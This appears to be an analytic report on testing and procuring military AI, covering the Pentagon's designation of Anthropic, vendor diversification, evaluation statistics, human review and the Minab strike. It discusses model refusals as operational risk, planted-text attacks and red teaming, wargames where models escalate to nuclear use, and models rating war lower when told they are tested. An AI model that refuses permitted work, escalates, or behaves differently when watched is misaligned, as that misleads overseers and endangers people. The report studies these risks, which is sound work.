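In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) describes this as the first such move against an American firm. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company had a top-secret facility clearance and, from July 2025, an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

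In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal warfare autonomously and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

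Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour after the order, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

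The government gave its reasons for the designation in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that its terms amounted to a veto. He also complained of a "hostile" attitude in the press and wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael later said the company had suggested the department could phone for an exception to its limits, which would do little to help a commander under attack.

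The Pentagon issued the designation under two procurement laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under one of them, section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description. She also found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and failed to consider milder measures. In court the government dropped its argument that Anthropic could access a deployed model and argued instead that the company might deliver a poisoned update. Lin noted that many other suppliers could do the same, and that the department had continued to negotiate with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Her ruling leaves the department free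 to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive. The majority attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute, not to Anthropic's views, and accepted the department's preference for excluding the company outright over reviewing each system.

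Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about hostile or deceptive acts. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor who enforces a contract term the government dislikes would have to give in or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued, among other things, that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, as does the permanent injunction in the California case, which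 the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes.

### Vendor limits as a security risk

The two rulings seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits. Lin found that the usage policy for military customers was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means to enforce it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The company cannot control a copy it has already delivered, but it decides how to train the next one, and the department cannot tell from the weights what a model will refuse to do.

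The appeals court pointed to government requests that Claude had refused. A prominent example in the litigation came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is reasonable evidence that refusals can surprise a customer, though only weak evidence of bad intent.

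For a commander, the effect of a refusal matters more than the motive. If the headquarters assistant declines to summarise casualty reports because it was trained to treat them as graphic violence, the briefing has a gap, whatever the developer intended. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter vital technology creates an operational risk even without any wish to sabotage. The institute adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Katsas, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), made a similar point about "overly constrained" models that might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

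The opposing argument is that a published limit is among the easiest supplier risks to manage. The department knew about both restrictions before it had to sign anything, and could plan around them or buy elsewhere. A supplier planning sabotage would also be unlikely to announce them. The National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading, a company could count as a supply-chain risk because it can send out software updates or cut off a customer who hasn't paid.

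Amodei's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare was also a warning from the people who had trained the model. If a department treats such warnings as disloyalty, suppliers will probably learn to keep quiet, which would do further harm.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts also set limits, excluding mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These sound much like Anthropic's two restrictions, so the subject of the limits cannot fully explain why the Pentagon treated the companies differently. The exact wording and who interprets it may matter more.

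The Pentagon has also tried to deal with refusals directly. It asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). Refusal rates are worth measuring, and the assistant's staff could do so by running a thousand realistic requests through each version before accepting it. However, a model that very rarely refuses will also carry out more requests that it ought to question, leaving the officer at the keyboard as the only check.

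Removing a supplier is itself risky, particularly in wartime. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude after the talks collapsed. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department expected to finish moving its classified work off them by October.

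Replacing one supplier took about half a year or more, with the Defense Secretary pushing for it. Contractors also had to certify that they were not using Claude in their defence work. A company cannot honestly certify this if it doesn't know which of its programs contain Claude, and an up-to-date bill of materials would save it a long search.

The assistant's staff need the same precautions against any supplier, whichever court is right about the law, because a designation removes one company but leaves the next with much the same power. The staff should keep a local copy, test each new version for refusals and have a replacement ready.

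### From one vendor to eight

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. By Kane and Chaudhry's count, this raised the number of approved frontier AI vendors from one to eight. Michael said the department wanted to diversify after its dispute with Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). He also called suppliers' guardrails negotiable.

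Extra suppliers make it less likely that the forces will be left without a model, but each one gives an attacker another way in. Suppose, for illustration, that every supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year and a 5% chance of delivering something an enemy has tampered with, independently of the others. The chance of having no model is 10% with one supplier, 1% with two and 0.1% with three, so each addition soon makes little difference. The chance that at least one supplier brings a tampered product onto the network rises from 5% with one supplier to about 10% with two and 34% with eight.

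Using more models also requires more evaluations. A model that changes four times a year and performs three tasks needs 12 evaluations a year, and five such models need 60. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon has not added the test facilities, staff or legal capacity to match its new list of vendors. If they are right, the department now depends less on one company but uses more models that it knows less well.

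The eight companies also cannot all replace one another. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the cloud computing on which models run, and that Reflection had not yet released a model. Two models in the same cloud will both fail if the cloud does, so the calculation is wrong to assume that their failures are independent. Nvidia is providing its open Nemotron models, which the department can inspect and modify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security. It does protect the department if a supplier withdraws, but an enemy can study the same files, and inspecting the billions of numbers in a model will not necessarily reveal a backdoor.

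Having more models to choose from does little to reduce dependence on the platform through which they are used. Many military users reached Claude through Palantir's Maven, and the models that replace it there will depend on the same software. Poland took on a similar dependence with a five-year deal for Maven, signed on 27 November and worth about $300 million. Its defence minister said that the servers, the data and "all the keys" would stay in Polish hands. *This Week in Palantalk*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, objects that this leaves open who updates the software and what Poland would do if the contract ended. Local servers would let Poland keep its data, but it would still need another system to move the data to and staff who had practised working without Maven.

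Using two models for the headquarters assistant, from different developers and on separately run servers, would remove much of the dependence on a single supplier but roughly double the testing. A third model would add as much work as the second but far less protection. The division would do better to spend that time checking that the second model can produce the morning summary.

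## Testing the system before it is used

Before a commander relies on a summary from either model, the staff need to know how often that model is wrong. Some tests take an afternoon on a spare server, while others take officers away from their jobs for weeks, so the quick ones should come first. There is little point in paying people to attack a model if a quick test would show that it leaves out half the reports even when few are coming in.

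The table below shows a possible plan for the hypothetical headquarters assistant. The pass marks are only examples, because the DoD leaves each organisation to choose its own.

| Test | Measure | Example of a pass mark | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under realistic conditions | Important reports missing from the summary, on past nights with known answers | No report of civilians on a supply route missing in 300 nights | All the nights come from one desert exercise |
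| Resistance to attack | Time a skilled team needs to corrupt the summary | No planted text alters the page built from unit reports in two weeks of trying | The team tries only attacks it already knows |
| Behaviour in a crisis | How often the suggested priorities change when only the tone or deadline of the request changes | No more than one night in 20 | The model behaves differently when it can tell that it is in a test |
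| Staff and system together | Important errors that reach the commander, with and without the assistant | Fewer with the assistant than without it | The officers know that somebody has planted errors |

The staff should agree on the pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise a team with a deadline will probably decide that whatever the system scored is good enough.

### Accuracy under realistic conditions

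The trial on 300 past nights measures accuracy, but its result carries over only to future nights that resemble the ones the officers picked.

Public figures suggest that the accuracy of Maven's image recognition depends heavily on conditions. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 and worked on video from ScanEagle drones. A week into combat trials, it recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. In figures made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts at the XVIII Airborne Corps, and its score fell below 30% in bad conditions. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

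The two tests probably used different images and counted different things as correct, so these figures don't show that the software got worse after 2017. The lower figures are also more than two years old, and the software has changed since then. No newer public figure seems to exist, even though the forces now use Maven widely.

A single accuracy figure can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. Software that finds nine of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles classifies about 95% of the vehicles correctly, but only nine of its roughly 59 alarms are real. Software that never reported a launcher would score 99% while missing all ten.

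Testers need to know what share of the launchers the software finds and what share of its alarms are correct. For the headquarters assistant, they would count how many important reports the summary includes and how many of the summary's statements are supported by a report.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue against using average human performance, such as the 84% for human analysts, as a pass mark. Software fails differently and less predictably than people do. Safety engineers also care about the harm that failures cause, which an average score does not measure. For example, a model that scores 85% could beat the analysts overall and still misread every vehicle under snow.

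Khlaaf and Myers West point out that there is no agreed level of acceptable risk for AI. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, had numbers to work with. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accepted in daily life.

The argument is convincing as a warning against relying on an average. But a headquarters still needs to compare the assistant with human officers, because without the assistant, a tired officer would have to read 200 reports before dawn and would also miss things. The headquarters could reasonably require the assistant to match the officers overall and to meet a separate, stricter limit on the worst kinds of failure.

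### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the assistant gets through all 300 nights without omitting a report of civilians on a supply route. The staff might conclude that it never will, but 300 successes cannot prove that. If the assistant fails on a share p of nights, and each night is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 nights is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The staff can find the highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record:

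> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, or ten failures in 1,000 uses. It could also be far lower, even zero. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. To lower it to one failure in 1,000 uses, the staff would need about 3,000 clean trials, which would take more than eight years at one trial a night.

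Whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable depends on how often people use the system. A daily summary would fail three or four times a year. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a tool that failed on 1% of targets would make more than three mistakes a day.

If the assistant fails once in the 300 nights, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If the engineers then fix the fault and rerun the test on the same nights, a clean result proves much less, because they have adjusted the assistant to pass on those nights. They need to retest it on nights they haven't used before.

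The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. To save effort, the staff might take 30 real nights and make ten versions of each by changing place names and times. If the assistant handles all ten versions of a night in the same way, the staff have only 30 independent trials, and the failure rate could still be nearly 10% even if the assistant passes every one.

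Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If only ten of the 300 nights had snow, the absence of failures on those ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in snow. A division that may have to fight in winter should collect data from more snowy nights before it adds more desert ones.

### Attacks by an enemy who adapts

All of this arithmetic treats future nights as random draws from the same pool as the test nights. Weather and tired radio operators roughly fit this assumption, but an enemy looks for the cases that make the system fail and then repeats them.

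For example, if one in every 1,000 ways of wording a planted instruction gets past the assistant's filters, a test with 300 randomly chosen wordings has a 74% chance of finding none that get through. The staff would then report a failure rate below 1%, which is true for random wordings. But an enemy who finds a wording that works, perhaps by practising on a similar commercial model, could publish it every night, and the assistant would fail each time until somebody noticed.

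A test of resistance to attack should measure how much effort a successful attack takes. The testers should know how the assistant works and have a copy to practise on, since they have only two weeks and an enemy may have months to learn the same things. They should also change their approach after each failure, because running through a fixed list of known attacks mostly shows whether the engineers already knew about those attacks.

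A red team needs only one working attack to prove that the system has a weakness. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a better team might have succeeded.

Military experience with this kind of testing is still limited. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which developed defences against deceptive inputs and public tools for testing them. Its successor is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Such attacks may work less well in the field, but Bastian also worries that an enemy could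 combine several attacks to do more harm than any one would alone.

SABER is meant to build an AI red team as a model for others and test it in a series of realistic exercises over 24 months. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The agency does not appear to have published any results yet. The exercises also cover autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, so a headquarters would learn little about planted text in a language model even from good results.

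The DoD's AI office has tried red teaming with people who know the work instead of professional attackers. Its first such exercise, in the spring of 2024, offered a financial bounty. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the second, which the office reported on in January 2025. More than 200 participants, including military clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and acting as a medical advice chatbot. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

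That is about four findings per participant, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without the number of attempts. The "potential" findings may also include duplicates and trivial complaints. The method is still worth copying, because a nurse will notice a wrong dose that a security engineer would miss. Similarly, an intelligence officer would notice that the assistant had confused two battalions with almost the same name.

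### Behaviour in a crisis

The headquarters assistant suggests priorities, so although it cannot start a war, a model biased towards force could push a staff towards it. Researchers have tested for this bias by putting language models in charge of countries in simulated crises.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the best-known early study, which Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. They gave five ready-made language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the role of national decision-makers. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally made a sudden violent or nuclear choice.

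In the same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

The models in both studies are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games, played against each other or against copies of themselves. Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power, and both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It picked the action from 30 descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

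At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents by giving nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by up to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step in both of those cases.

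A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for counting these accidents in the totals for each model. Payne explains them in the text, but anyone who reads only the results table will think that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in 14% of its games.

The most useful finding for testers is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A tester who had tried only open-ended scenarios would have called it the most restrained of the three models. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

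The 95% figure needs more caution than it got in the headlines. It comes from 21 games between three models, which are far from independent trials. The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action on a turn usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so models that escalated were to some extent playing well.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used more ordinary crises. They gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of American students in four training simulations, including one about Greenland and the Arctic and one about Taiwan. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

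Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The drop in agreement between them suggests that a test should run for several rounds, because a model that resembles a human staff early in a crisis may stop doing so later. Disagreeing with students does not prove that a model has bad judgement.

### From games to advice

Critics doubt that games like these predict what a model would tell a real staff. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models produce data about models and are little help in understanding crises that people control. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from a literature that covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends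 on it, and discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, adds that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay gave models doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran detailed scenarios hundreds of times. Nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. Most conflicts ended in stalemate or bargaining. These outcomes look less catastrophic than those in Payne's tournament, although the material Keay chose must have shaped them too.

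In a headquarters, unlike in any of these games, officers question the model, know things it doesn't and can reject every option it offers. This difference is a good reason not to treat 95% as a forecast, but a weaker reason to skip crisis tests, because the games measure the model itself, which a buyer wants to know about.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested advice more directly, by asking eight models to recommend what a state should do in each of 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the state and the wording and ran every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, and either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

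These rates are far below Payne's, which supports the critics' view that the format strongly influences the result. But the recommendations were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding two sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

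An officer who asks once will see one of those answers and won't know that asking again might have produced a different one. This is a problem for a staff whether or not the answers are warlike. The benchmark is limited because it used multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time.

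The wording of a question can also determine whether a model answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave one of two fictional nations nuclear weapons and set the rules so that launching them always won. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal under one wording is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse under another.

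Models may also give safer answers when their input indicates that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate from 0 to 100 their willingness to start a war in 32 scenarios. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half the runs, the prompt began with a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With this sentence, the average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score went down.

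The sentence also changed which factor most influenced the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models; with it, civilian deaths mattered most for 12. This was mainly because the chance of success counted for less, as Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight of civilian deaths. The result shows that a reassuring score can come from the wording of the test. It does not show that any model was being deceptive, and the sentence was much blunter than anything a careful tester would write.

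The headquarters staff can use these studies to decide what to vary when they test the assistant. They could give it the same night's reports twice, once with an added line saying that the corps commander wants an answer in ten minutes, and compare the priorities it suggests. They should run each version several times, because ordinary variation between runs could otherwise look like an effect of the deadline. The requests should look exactly like those from a normal night, with no mention of a test.

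### Staff and system together

A summary can be accurate and still make the staff worse at their jobs, for instance if they stop reading the reports behind it. The final test therefore compares officers who use the assistant with officers who work without it on the same nights, and counts the important errors that reach the commander. The testers should plant some errors in the drafts, because a good model may make too few to measure how well the officers catch them.

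Measuring whether the assistant helps officers catch important reports takes more people and time than most exercises allow. If officers working alone miss 10% of important reports and the testers hope the assistant will halve that, they need about 430 important reports in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. With 20 such reports a night, that is 22 mornings with the assistant and 22 without. Half the officers should start with the assistant and half without it, because people improve with practice.

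The Army has practised with Maven on a large scale. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps began a series of experiments called Scarlet Dragon in late 2020 and ran at least ten rounds. CSET presents the series as a success story in which frontline soldiers and technology companies developed the system together.

Repeated trials with real users are good for finding problems such as a misplaced button or a map that loads too slowly. They are less suited to deciding whether the system is safe to use, because the users who helped design it know its quirks and want it to succeed. Tests with officers who have never seen the system would show more fairly how the next division will cope with it. The headline goal was also speed, 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for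 each target.

Exercises can mislead in other ways. Officers who know that someone has planted errors will check more carefully than they would in routine work, and a two-day trial will end before they get bored and become less careful. The staff can reduce both problems by running the trial for several weeks and planting errors only rarely, though a longer trial also delays the system's introduction.

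### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's leadership regards such delays as dangerous. In its January 2026 AI strategy, usually called the AI Acceleration Strategy, the Department of War (2026) tells the forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles in contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

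The strategy also directs the department's AI office to arrange deliveries so that the forces can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. In remarks reported by Air University, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers in testing and authorisation now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

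There is a serious argument for deploying AI faster. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports the view of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the department has historically deployed too little AI. A long test can also lead to casualties if the system would have spotted an ambush in the meantime. Commercial models change so fast that a year of testing may end with the approval of a model that its developer no longer supports. The Zero Energy results showed that one generation of models can make a large difference, so a defender with older tools may be badly outmatched.

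The case for delay starts with the department's limited ability to test models. Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old rules but argue that this was not enough, because the department's capacity to evaluate models has not kept pace with its purchases. They point to a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so the figures describe older models, but the wide range is a good reason to test each model on the task it will do.

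Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because if nobody knows how a model fails, soldiers will learn not to trust it and will work around it. The strategy set seven priority projects, with first demonstrations due by July 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status. The delay could have many causes, but it suggests that testing rules were not the only thing slowing the projects down.

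Khlaaf and Myers West go further and reject the idea that speed brings security. They argue that talk of a race with China lowers standards that American engineers kept even during the nuclear arms race, and that an enemy will exploit the resulting weaknesses. They are right that the race does not make an insecure system safer. But they do not explain how a commander should choose between an imperfect tool this month and a better-tested one next year.

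Much of the conflict between testing and the 30-day target disappears if each test and each use is considered separately. A computer can run the assistant through 300 past nights in a day or two, and a red team can do useful work in two weeks, so both fit into 30 days, but a trial with 44 mornings of staff work does not. The strategy calls for the ability to deploy new models within 30 days and does not explicitly require every headquarters to switch. A headquarters could therefore start using a new model for travel forms within the month and have it draft summaries alongside the old model, while the commander keeps reading the old model's summaries until the staff trial ends.

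Congress has ordered the department to produce common rules for these tests. WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework by June 2027, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. Section 1534 creates a task force on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where the forces can try out AI without risk to live systems.

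The framework is due 17 months after the strategy, so the forces may use many new models before it exists. Congress also did not ask for a list of banned or high-risk uses, which the Biden administration's framework had included. It is also unclear how binding the new framework will be. The board cannot waive the statute, but it might be able to waive testing procedures that the department has written to comply with the statute.

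If the board waives a test, the headquarters should record which one and why in the assistant's authorisation file. Otherwise, an authorising official who sees no result for the attack test might assume the assistant passed it.

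## Keeping human checks effective at high speed

An AI assistant that passes every test will still sometimes be wrong. The intelligence officer who edits its draft is the last person likely to notice an error before the commander reads it. In targeting, the people who approve a proposed strike do the same job. How much these people lower the risk depends on what they can see, how long they have and what happens when one of them says no.

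### What a check needs

The officer needs information that did not come from the assistant. If the draft leaves out the refugees on the eastern road, the officer can discover the omission only by reading the original unit reports. To check a proposed target, the officer could use a recent satellite image, a civilian map or the opinion of an analyst who hasn't seen how the software labelled the building.

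Officers need time to use that information. An officer with 15 minutes to read 200 unit reports has four and a half seconds for each, barely enough to skim it. The headquarters could allow an hour, or it could ask the officer to check one subject properly, such as civilians on supply routes, and accept that the rest goes unchecked. Either would be more honest than having the officer sign as if they had read everything.

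A reviewer who finds a problem with a target must also be able to block it. If the reviewer can only attach a comment, a commander in a hurry may approve the target without reading it. A refusal should hold until a more senior officer overrides it and signs for that decision. Reviewers must also be able to refuse without being penalized, and they can't if supervisors judge them by how many targets they approve per hour.

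The reviewer should write down the reason for each decision. An investigator can't tell from 1,000 entries that all read "approved" why each decision was made. An entry such as "image from 26 February, six patrol boats, no civilian entrance" takes half a minute to write and is hard to write without looking at the image.

### How automation bias defeats a check

Automation bias can make a human check worthless even when every required signature is given. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. They missed about four in ten of the events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed almost none. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students who had it took that action, even though correct gauges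 in front of them contradicted it. In later experiments, the group found that adding a second crew member did not reduce these errors but making people answer for their accuracy did, which supports requiring written reasons.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in a simulation. Some participants received advice from an AI tool or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they made the adviser sound.

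People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people took the advice also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make a staff more likely to over-trust it. It doesn't prove this, because they assigned the advice at random but could not assign people's knowledge of AI. The participants were also members of the public who had not spent months using the software and whose decisions put no lives at risk. Officers may do better because of their training, or worse because they are tired and have seen the software be right hundreds of times.

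In 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and a person decided to fire with almost no independent information. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and that their training stressed quick reactions and trust in the system. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which might have given the operators a fuller picture.

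Supervisors have trouble spotting automation bias because a careless reviewer usually looks competent. If only ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 99% of the time, and faster than a colleague who checks. Supervisors may discover the ten errors too late to prevent the strikes.

Adding reviewers helps only if they use different evidence. If five people each miss a wrong entry 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if all five rely on the same outdated database entry, they give no more protection than one reviewer, and perhaps less, because each may assume that another checked the source.

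### The staffing arithmetic

A force that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours strikes one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers work in parallel, so the number needed depends on the total review time. Spending 20 minutes on each target takes about 333 hours. Finishing those reviews within the same day requires 42 reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift.

Reviewers need breaks. If each shift has six productive hours instead of eight, the number of reviewers needed rises to 56, and adding a second independent reviewer for every target doubles it to 112. That is a large specialised team, but it is small for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day. At about 340 targets a day, the average for the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, a single 20-minute review of each target would need only 15 people, assuming eight productive hours per shift.

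Reviewing targets in advance makes human checks easier. If reviewers have five days before the first strike, nine of them can give 1,000 targets 20 minutes each. The 20 minutes is an assumption. It might be enough to compare two satellite images and look at a map, but not to order a new image or settle a disagreement between analysts. At four hours per target, the same list would take 4,000 hours, or 100 people for five days. A sensible staff would give every target the short review and keep the long one for sites where reviewers find something odd.

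### The school in the target database

Several human checks failed on the same target in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Satellite images, videos and lists of the dead show what stood on the site and what happened to it on 28 February 2026. Most of what is known about how the target was approved comes from unnamed officials, many of them describing a Pentagon inquiry that was still unreleased in mid-October.

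In 2013 the school building and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard were part of one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The building stood fewer than 100 yards from the base (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

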